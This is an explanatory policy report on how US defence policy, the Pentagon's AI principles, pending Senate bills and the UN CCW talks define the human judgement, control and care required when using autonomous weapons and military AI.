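# Human judgement and care in the use of autonomous weapons and military AI

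## What is asked of the person who uses an AI-enabled weapon?

Autonomous weapon systems are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Other military uses of AI include missiles that steer themselves to a target a person has chosen and software that sifts intelligence and proposes targets to a headquarters. Armed forces want such tools because they are fast and keep working when an enemy jams the radio link between weapon and operator. Critics fear that machines will strike the wrong people and that nobody will be held responsible. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

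Governments have so far placed much of the burden on the people who use these weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and for "appropriate care" from those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In September 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works in Geneva, agreed by consensus on a text that requires control and human judgement. Reuters reported in *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) that the treaty's members promised in November to hold further talks on rules within two years but left open whether the rules will be legally binding.

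The judgement and care asked of a person depend on when they become involved in an attack and how much a machine has done by then.

### One attack, from detection to strike

Suppose an army is under fire from a lorry-mounted rocket launcher that hides at the edge of a town and moves after every salvo. Somebody first has to find it. Drones, satellites and radio receivers produce far more material than analysts can look through, but image-recognition software can go through all of it and flag whatever resembles a launcher. Somebody then has to determine whether a flagged object is a launcher or a crane lorry with its boom folded. A classifier will attach a label and a score, but the score reflects only how well the picture fits the patterns the software learned in training, not whether the crew is trying to surrender.

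Selecting the launcher means choosing it from the list of possible targets as something to attack. Software can rank the list by threat, or by which targets will soon move. A commander then weighs the value of destroying the launcher against the harm a strike would probably do to people nearby, and either chooses the weapon and the hour or drops the idea. AI can estimate blast damage and suggest which weapon to use. During the engagement, it can time the shot and guide the munition over the last part of its flight. Staff then assess the result, often from images taken before and after the strike, which software can compare. If the assessment wrongly shows the launcher intact, a second strike may hit the wreck and anyone who has come to help.

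With an autonomous weapon, the commander decides first, by approving the launch of a munition that will search an area for anything matching its target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as marking a target. The weapon then finds, identifies and selects the target. The commander's decision therefore covers a kind of object, in a place, over a period of time, and may not have been about the particular object the weapon selects.

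Diplomats are negotiating where one step ends and the next begins. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, which covers a September 2025 session of the Geneva talks, one of the week's most debated issues was which functions should define an autonomous weapon, particularly the word "identify". The chair's draft at that session referred to systems that select and engage a target. By December, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the running draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), had "identify, select, and engage". On a strict reading, the added word narrows the definition, since a weapon has to perform all three tasks to count.

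### Autonomous, semi-autonomous, and software that only recommends

The American categories depend on who selects the target. The Congressional Research Service notes that they are based on the operator's role and have little to do with how sophisticated the technology is. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and destroys the ones it detects. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, though it predates the present wave of AI by decades. The newer Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous in 2025, reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and attack targets with no radio link to an operator.

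A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With early versions of the American Switchblade 600, for example, a person flew the munition to a chosen target and gave up control only for the final dive, when the guidance system could keep pursuing the target even if the link failed. Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, a weapon can track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in, and still be semi-autonomous, as long as the operator decides which targets to select.

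The boundary is less clear for groups of targets. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a difficult case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive is unclear on whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they did, it would be hard to say that a person had selected each of those tanks.

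A decision-support system is software that gathers or analyses information and recommends targets or actions, but leaves the decision to attack to a person. For example, a program might read drone footage and intercepted calls and put ten proposed targets, with coordinates, on a staff officer's screen. The American directive covers neither systems that are not weapons nor unguided munitions, so an army could fire unguided shells at a building on the software's recommendation and the directive would not apply. The law of war and the Pentagon's general principles on AI still would. Some companies are already moving beyond decision support. Scale AI, an American firm, has described what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and give commanders proposed courses of action. Just Security finds it unclear where this would fall under the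 Pentagon's definitions.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses other terms. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for a person to select the target, "on the loop" if the weapon proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if the weapon needs no one to do either. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. But they are shorthand and not part of the American rule. Before the 2023 revision, the Washington think tank CSIS observed in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the revised directive's glossary has no entry for it.

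Labels such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's position in the process, but not what the person knows, how much time they have, or whether they can realistically refuse. An officer who approves every strike, forty in an hour, each from a label, a score and a small image, is in the loop. Another officer spends a day studying shipping traffic, then launches an anti-ship munition into an empty stretch of sea, with a search time of half an hour and a target profile that fits the radar of one class of warship. The second officer is out of the loop once the weapon is flying, but has almost certainly made the better-considered decision.

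Whether a human is in the loop or on it also depends on how a weapon is used, not just on its hardware. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can reportedly run a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, doctrine keeps a human in the loop by requiring the operator to make the final call on each target. The maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes, but a 2021 UN report on its use in Libya led some analysts to conclude that it had attacked retreating forces autonomously. The maker disputes this.

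The American text defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, the chair of the Geneva talks stated for the record that the group's working characterisation depends on what a system is *capable* of doing, regardless of its designers' intent. A drone like the Altius could therefore be semi-autonomous under the American definition and autonomous under the Geneva one, even when the operator does exactly the same thing.

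### Judgement, control and care

If a person's place in the loop is a poor guide to the quality of a decision, the wording of the rules matters more, and people often confuse judgement, control and care. Judgement is a person's own assessment of whether an attack is lawful and right in the circumstances, which they can make before activating a weapon or while it is in use. Control is the power to determine, limit or stop what the weapon does. Care is diligence in conduct, shown by whether someone checked the map, read the warning or asked for a second image.

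In the town example, a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to dive on, is closing in on the supposed launcher. An intelligence officer glances at the video, concludes that the vehicle is a crane lorry and that the strike would be wrong, and goes to lunch without telling anyone. The officer has judgement but shows no care, and has no means of controlling the weapon. The operator has an abort switch but is looking at another screen and has formed no view about the vehicle, and so has only control. The technician who prepared the munition took care, going through the checklist twice and fixing a fault in the map data, but knows nothing about the target and cannot call the weapon back. The unit as a whole has judgement, control and care, but in different people, and the munition is about to hit a crane lorry.

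An army could therefore follow a rule that required any one of these and still get the attack badly wrong. Much of the argument about wording comes from this. In the American reading, as the Congressional Research Service explains it, judgement over the use of force means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, tends to ask for both judgement and control. Its June 2026 paper for policymakers refers to operators who "retain control and judgement" over force (ICRC, 2026). The text agreed in Geneva also pairs the words, but Türkiye stated before its adoption, according to the same United Nations transcript, that they set no new legal standard and do not call for constant direct control at every phase of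 a weapon's use.

### The law that applies to every attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies, whatever the new texts add. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule on precautions requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. Lawyers judge these decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time.

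A user's judgement depends on reading the situation correctly, and situations change. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A target profile may match the bus equally well whether or not it is carrying soldiers. For that reason the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. It also links predictability to distinction, because users who cannot anticipate and limit a weapon's effects as the law requires risk attacking indiscriminately. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the United States argued the opposite case, that automated identification and engagement can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk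 to civilians. Both can be true of different weapons in different places, since a radar in the desert is easier to identify as a lawful target than a bus.

A legal review is a state's check, before it fields a weapon, that its forces can use the weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires such reviews, but several military powers, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined this 1977 treaty. The American directive nevertheless requires them as a matter of policy. Passing a review does little to show that a given strike is lawful, because the review covers the weapon and its intended use, and a lawful weapon is easy to use unlawfully. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to how people then use it.

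### What is in dispute

The appropriate level of judgement depends on the target. Hardly anyone expects a sailor to deliberate over each missile that is seconds from hitting the ship, and a missile cannot be a civilian. The question is harder when the targets are people. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat situations in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law, and it wants a ban on such use. States that reject a ban have to explain how a judgement about a class of targets, made before launch, can be good enough if someone is surrendering when the weapon arrives.

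A machine can be reliable but not diligent, which raises the question of whether a commander who relies on one has taken care. If the machine misidentifies vehicles less often than a tired soldier does, one might say that the commander has. Or one might say that the commander must still make an effort to check, however low the machine's error rate. After a strike goes wrong, an inspection based on the first view would examine the software's test record, while one based on the second would examine what the commander did that morning.

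The judgement asked of a person using an AI-enabled weapon is hard to put into a written rule. Requiring two people to examine every target for one minute would be easy to verify but unworkable aboard a ship under attack. Requiring "appropriate" judgement would cover every situation but give a commander very little guidance. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, Russia accepted at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control is important for compliance with the law, but wanted to leave its forms and methods to each state. Austria called for negotiations on a protocol, warning that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

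## What does United States policy require of commanders and operators?

The United States has had a written national policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), or Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a new version in January 2023. The directive is an internal order to the armed forces and the Pentagon's civilian offices. The Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, although the defence act for the 2024 budget year requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it.

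As the Congressional Research Service points out, American policy does not prohibit developing or using weapons that choose their own targets, though some news reports have described the directive as a ban on them. The directive places duties on the people who build and use these weapons, and requires senior officials' approval for some of them.

### A duty to design and a duty to take care

The policy first requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This duty falls on the people who order, build and test weapons: the secretaries of the military departments, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of the defence agencies. They must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, write tactics for the weapon, give operators controls they can understand,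 and certify that the operators have been trained.

The design duty is to "allow" commanders to exercise judgement, so a weapon can meet it whether or not any commander does. Suppose the planning screen of an anti-ship munition shows the shipping lanes, the target profile and the weapon's known errors, and a commander clicks through all of it in four seconds. The weapon still complies, although the commander has exercised almost no judgement.

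A separate clause requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use "appropriate care". They must also obey the law of war, any treaties that apply, the weapon's safety rules and their own rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how they may use force. The safety rules deal with accidents, such as a munition going off in its launcher. The U.S. Department of Defense defines them in the directive's glossary but does not define "care" or "appropriate".

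The clause lists care alongside the legal obligations, so it presumably requires more than obeying them. An officer might launch at a lawful target, within the rules of engagement, without having read a notice that last week's software update changed what the sensor classifies as a warship. If the munition hits the right ship, the officer may well have broken no rule on the list, but it would be odd to say the officer had used appropriate care.

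The conduct clause applies equally to the admiral who authorises an attack and the sailor at the console. It does not divide the work between them or specify who should have read the notice.

### What "appropriate" can vary with

The US government explained its use of the word "appropriate" in an August 2018 white paper on human-machine interaction, written for the Geneva talks. In a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the government called it "a flexible term" because no single level of human judgement suits every context. It said the level can differ between weapons, domains of warfare, types of warfare and operational contexts, and even between functions of the same weapon.

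Some examples make that list concrete. A torpedo hunting a submarine in deep water will encounter few things it should not hit, whereas a drone over a market will encounter mostly civilians and civilian property. A tank is a fairly reliable sign of the enemy in a war between regular armies, but a pickup truck in an insurgency is not. An air-defence battery needs closer supervision beside a civilian flight path than in an empty desert. Even within a single missile, the choice of target should involve human deliberation, while the angle of the fins need not.

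The United States had already made a similar argument at the UN in 2016, when, according to Just Security, its mission described the wording as deliberately vague because the right level of judgement changes with the environment. Just Security adds that the right level also depends on the time available and the ways a weapon might fail, and notes that the phrase still has no formal or agreed definition.

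The same flexibility explains why American officials separate judgement from manual control. A person can decide to use a weapon before launching it, and steering it by hand afterwards adds nothing to that decision. A homing missile will usually land closer to the chosen point than one steered with a joystick by a frightened young operator, so giving up manual control can bring the result closer to what the person decided.

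This argument holds as long as the situation at impact resembles the one the person judged. If a school bus stops beside the target after launch, an operator with a working abort switch can still stop the strike, but a commander who only made a careful judgement an hour earlier has no way to intervene. A judgement made in advance becomes less reliable over time, and this happens faster in a town than at sea. The American wording can accommodate this, since an hour-old judgement might be appropriate at sea and not in a town, but it doesn't indicate how old a judgement can be before it stops being appropriate.

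### Is the phrase too vague?

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that the phrase is too vague. Neither a commander nor an investigator reviewing the commander's conduct afterwards can tell from the directive whether two minutes with a target image is enough.

The Pentagon could have specified levels of judgement for different classes of weapon. It did something similar in the directive's exemptions from senior review, described below, which set out in some detail which defensive weapons qualify, against what kind of target and in what sort of attack. The usual defence of leaving the level open is that one fixed level would be wrong for most weapons, since a level strict enough for a drone over a town would be unworkable on a ship under missile attack. This seems obviously right, but it does not answer the objection, because a standard can vary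 between weapons and still be specific.

A better defence is that the detail belongs lower down, in the tactics, training and rules of engagement for each weapon, where officers can change it as technology changes without reopening the whole policy. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a new policy on AI may be out of date in six months (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

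Outsiders can seldom read the lower-level rules. The law of armed conflict also relies on a loose standard, the reasonable commander, but courts have applied it in published judgments that people can criticise. Nobody has published comparable decisions on what counts as an "appropriate" level of human judgement. Human Rights Watch's complaint is therefore stronger as an objection to secrecy than to the word "appropriate".

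### "Judgment and care" in the AI Ethical Principles

The directive addresses judgement and care in separate clauses. The five AI Ethical Principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020, combine them. Under the first principle, "Responsible", personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.

This principle goes further than the directive's duty to design weapons that allow human judgement, because it requires people to exercise that judgement. The commander who clicked through the planning screen in four seconds used a weapon that complied with the directive, but did not meet the principle. The principle also covers every military use of AI, including software that recommends targets or predicts when a lorry will need new brakes. It does not cover weapons without AI. A radar-hunting drone that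 follows simple fixed rules can be fully autonomous, but only the directive's clauses and the law would bind its users.

The other principles are "Equitable", "Traceable", "Reliable" and "Governable". The first three require, respectively, deliberate steps against unintended bias, staff who adequately understand the technology, and testing for defined uses. "Governable", the closest of the four to a demand for control, requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The United States therefore holds that judgement does not require manual control, but the Pentagon still asks for some control over weapons that use AI.

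The principles still seem to apply. The 2023 directive reproduces all five and requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, describes the "Responsible AI" programme as the Pentagon's way of putting them into practice, and gives no sign that anyone has withdrawn them. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security revoked a Biden-era memorandum and its associated guidance, but the principles date from Trump's first term and the new memorandum does not mention them.

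Their practical standing is less certain. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that puts speed first. According to GAO, the strategy clarified that Responsible AI means using models free of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. A programme that began as a way to build trust in AI systems now also serves to keep suppliers from imposing such restrictions. This changes what Responsible AI officials are likely to work on, but it does not contradict the duty of judgement and care.

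GAO also found that the office in charge of the programme is short of staff and has trouble coordinating with other parts of the Pentagon. It recommended that the office decide who does what in its Responsible AI forum and how often the forum should meet. This suggests that the programme is still at a rather early stage of organisation, although its principles are six years old. Officials say that AI-enabled weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

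### The senior review

The directive's main constraint is its approval process. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must approve it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

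Before development, the reviewers must verify that the design would let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement when forces plan and use the weapon as expected. They must also verify that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Finally, they check that the weapon would finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intends, and that it would otherwise stop or request input from the operator.

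Before a weapon is fielded, the services must demonstrate to reviewers that the weapon and its controls, doctrine and training allow people to exercise judgement and to use it with appropriate care. The requirement to show care is new at this stage, which makes sense because the services cannot show that operators will use a weapon carefully before it is built. The reviewers also look for a completed legal review, a plan to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and data, and proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it starts doing something unintended.

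A weapon is fielded when it is made available for operational use, which includes a prototype that a unit takes to war but not one used in an exercise or experiment. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the weapon or its use no longer matches what was approved. For software that is updated often, it matters a great deal who decides whether a change is substantial. A working group of officials, including lawyers, testers and the Pentagon's AI office, can advise the military services on whether a weapon needs the senior review.

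Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and engage only materiel
- operator-supervised weapons that engage only materiel to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel

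Materiel is military equipment, as opposed to people. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles fits the second exemption, provided that a sailor can stop it. The duties of judgement and care still apply to these weapons, which also go through ordinary procurement and legal checks. The people who buy them must also document why the exemption applies.

None of the exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as its targets. Such a weapon needs senior approval at both stages, but the directive does not impose the ban that the ICRC wants.

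Commanders in the field cannot widen an exemption on their own. The directive requires combatant commanders, who run American operations in each part of the world, to use weapons in ways consistent with how the weapons were tested and approved and how their operators were trained. A commander would need new approval before using software approved for shooting down rockets to target the crews who launch them.

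In cases of urgent military need, the officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for the 2026 budget year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver. Until the end of 2029, another law requires annual reports to the defence committees on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. Congress should therefore know much more than the public about how the review works. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed that the United States has developed such a weapon.

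### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The central phrases about judgement and care survived the 2023 revision almost word for word. Several provisions around them did change.

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
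| Lost radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No equivalent rule |
| Exemption for defensive weapons | Crewed bases and platforms | Also uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot remove the legal review | No stated exception for the legal review |
| AI | No separate rules | AI Ethical Principles apply |

The new wording on testing is weaker but more realistic, since no test programme can ensure how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool it. The 2023 glossary also allows for some failure. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. This does not mean cutting the risk as far as possible by never firing.

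The removal of the lost-link rule in 2023 probably matters less than it appears to. In 2012 the Department of Defense barred semi-autonomous weapons on drones from selecting and attacking targets that no authorised person had chosen if the drone lost contact. Under the 2023 text, a drone designed to do this has an autonomous mode, so it loses its exemption and goes to the senior reviewers. The 2012 text already let those reviewers approve weapons outside its standard categories. The change does remove a clear rule that engineers could design to without asking anyone.

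The 2012 text let the deputy secretary waive the reviewers' checks in an emergency, except for the legal review. The 2023 text drops that exception. However, a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they buy or modify. On a careful reading, a weapon covered by a waiver still needs a lawyer's review, but three senior officials no longer have to confirm that it took place.

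The 2023 directive refers to an "operator" where the 2012 version referred to a "human operator". The change means very little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", which excludes machines.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, however autonomous, or to mines, unexploded munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually by wire or laser. Excluding mines is a little strange, since a mine attacks whatever sets it off when its user may be hundreds of miles away, but mines have long had their own rules.

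The directive also excludes unarmed platforms. A scout drone that finds a column of vehicles and sends the coordinates to an artillery battery does not need the approval of three senior officials, even if its software did most of the target selection. As more target selection moves from weapons to the networks around them, the directive will cover a smaller share of the decisions it was written for.

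The directive also contains no general requirement for a person to approve each attack. It defines a category of weapon that attacks without further intervention by an operator, and sets out how to get one approved. A Defense Department official nonetheless cited the directive when telling NOTUS that the department's policies include "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This may accurately describe current practice, as Just Security knows of no report that American forces have deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon.

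### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directed the secretary of defense (whom it calls the secretary of war) to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. A few months earlier, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model in fully autonomous weapons. As of 6 December 2026 there was no public sign of a revised directive, so the 2023 version remains the latest available text. The Pentagon could have finished a revision without publishing it, since the law requires notice of changes to the directive to go to the defence committees, not to the public.

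The memorandum describes the new version only in broad terms. The update should lead the Pentagon to adopt AI deliberately and to choose systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's four aims of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It criticises America's competitors for neglecting "appropriate human oversight", but does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon could keep, define or replace that phrase and still follow the president's instructions.

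*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Michael Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen. Horowitz used to run the Pentagon office that handles requests for senior review, and he worked on the 2023 revision. He considers an update to the weapons rules sensible, given how quickly the technology is changing, and thinks a version that is easier for the public to understand would be better. He finds more continuity than change in the memorandum as a whole, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to put the revised weapons rules into law once they exist.

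Some Democrats expect a weaker policy. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the department was considering, and told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill would make it easier to go to war. A yearly review would let the Pentagon tighten a rule that had failed in combat, or loosen one that commanders found inconvenient, without having to change the word "appropriate".

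### The bills in Congress

A statute would be harder to change than a directive. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require the military to incorporate "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it plans attacks with AI. The bill would also bar AI from deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon, put some of the directive's testing rules into law, and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons.

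The provision on planning would apply the directive's phrase on human judgement to the stage when staff and software draw up an attack, which is well beyond the directive's own scope. The phrase would still be vague, because the bill does not explain what the judgement consists of. Horowitz nevertheless sees a chance for Congress to write the central role of people in decisions on force into law. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it, which was before the September deadline for the new directive. Congress was still working on the annual defence bill in early December.

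Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a much stricter bill on 8 June, which went to the Armed Services Committee. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Pentagon to identify an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. That commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". The weapon's design would have to require the commander to do this, whereas the directive requires only that a design allow judgement. The military would also have to record how each target was selected and what the operator did, in enough detail for someone to check afterwards.

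The bill would make the AI Ethical Principles, as they stood on 1 January 2025, a legal requirement for these weapons. The Pentagon would have to publish any revision to the principles 30 days before it took effect. The bill would also revive the lost-link rule and extend it to autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. One of the main reasons for building such weapons is that they can keep working when communications are jammed, so the rule could remove much of their military value. It is unclear whether an operator could satisfy the rule by choosing a whole class of targets before launch.

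Other parts of the draft would probably cause trouble in practice. Under the draft, the accountable commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That could be a general several headquarters away who has never heard of the target and is not the best person to exercise judgement over it. The definition of an autonomous weapon covers anything that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Because of the "or", a missile that can identify a tank but waits for a person to select it seems to count as autonomous, even though it also fits the bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

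### A command for autonomous warfare

While the revision is overdue, the Pentagon is building an organisation to use more of these weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by rapidly building and sustaining affordable uncrewed forces. Like most mission statements, it does not mention judgement or care.

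The directive mostly gives one set of duties to the organisations that design weapons and train their operators, and another to the combatant commanders who use them. Special Operations Command has both, because it buys some of its own equipment. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" too, so a single headquarters could buy a drone, certify its operators and be responsible for the care they take in using it. This might make responsibility easier to trace. But the people under pressure to field drones quickly would also decide whether the operators are ready, and the three senior officials would be the main outside check on weapons that are not exempt.

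A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, and the Pentagon planned to discuss the proposed powers with lawmakers by the end of December. According to the memo Vincent obtained, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act.

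## What have other governments and the UN talks agreed on?

The Pentagon's wording binds only American forces. Governments that wanted a common rule took the question to the CCW. Its members agreed in 2013 to convene an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block proposed wording. Delegates have spent years looking for language about people and machines that no member would block.

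### "Meaningful human control" and the 2019 principle

The British organisation Article 36, named after the treaty article on legal reviews, began promoting "meaningful human control" in 2013, and campaigners for a treaty adopted the term. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude nominal control, such as an officer pressing a button to approve forty strikes in an hour, which protects nobody. Supporters also feared that nobody could be held responsible if a weapon without meaningful control hit the wrong people. By 2017, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3*, perhaps the most crucial issue in the talks was whether weapons outside "meaningful human control" complied with the law.

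The phrase left unclear how much control was meaningful, and the treaties on the conduct of attacks do not use it. A government that accepted the phrase risked having others define it later in a way that ruled out weapons the government already owned.

In 2019 the group got round the problem by adding a principle on "human-machine interaction" to the ten guiding principles it had drawn up the year before. The treaty's members endorsed all eleven that November. Under the new principle, this interaction can take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life, and should ensure that any use of the weapon is lawful. The quality and extent of the interaction depend on the operational context and on what the weapon can do. Under another of the eleven, people remain responsible for the use of these weapons.

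Every delegation could accept "interaction" because the word by itself commits them to almost nothing. A sailor who switches on a ship's gun interacts with it, and so does the programmer who wrote its target profile. Opponents of new rules therefore gave up very little. Supporters of a treaty still got an acknowledgement that the human role has to be good enough to keep the weapon's use lawful. The reference to a weapon's whole life also suited the United States, because its directive places many of its duties on the people who design and test weapons.

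### The rolling text

In 2023 the treaty's members asked the group for a set of elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This let delegates draft treaty-like clauses without accepting that there would ever be a new treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a working draft in 2024 and kept revising it, so people call it the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two more, from December 2025 and June 2026, followed by two drafts of the group's final report.

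The draft's main phrase on the human role was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Judgement" was the United States' term and "control" was the campaigners'. "Context-appropriate" gave the United States the flexibility it had long claimed for the word "appropriate". Campaigners did not get the word "meaningful", but the "and" meant that a state would have to provide both judgement and control. An operator who had an abort switch but did not know what the target was would not be enough.

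The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) welcomed "growing convergence" around the phrase. In den Bosch had written a background paper on its meaning, but Reaching Critical Will reports that delegates at the session were still debating what the phrase meant.

Pakistan offered a fairly clear reading of human judgement and human control, which the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 describes in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). In Pakistan's reading, human judgement means answering questions such as whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken the feasible steps to reduce it. Human control is the ability to act on the answers by starting or suspending an attack, or changing its method or target. Fixing the area, duration and kind of target in advance also counts as control.

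On this reading, a commander can exercise some control over a munition before launch, for example by confining it to an empty stretch of sea for half an hour. Control therefore doesn't require manual steering, which addresses much of the American worry. This doesn't settle whether limits set in advance are enough when nobody can intervene afterwards, and most of the practical disagreement is about that question.

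Support for the draft grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Automated Decision Research. By August 2026 more than 70 countries were ready to do so, including 66 members of the treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition that campaigns for a ban on some autonomous weapons and rules for the rest.

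### "Good faith human judgement and care"

At the session of 2–6 March 2026, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report*, Vol. 14, No. 2). "Judgement" and "care" already appeared in the Pentagon's policies. "Good faith" added a legal test of whether the person acted honestly.

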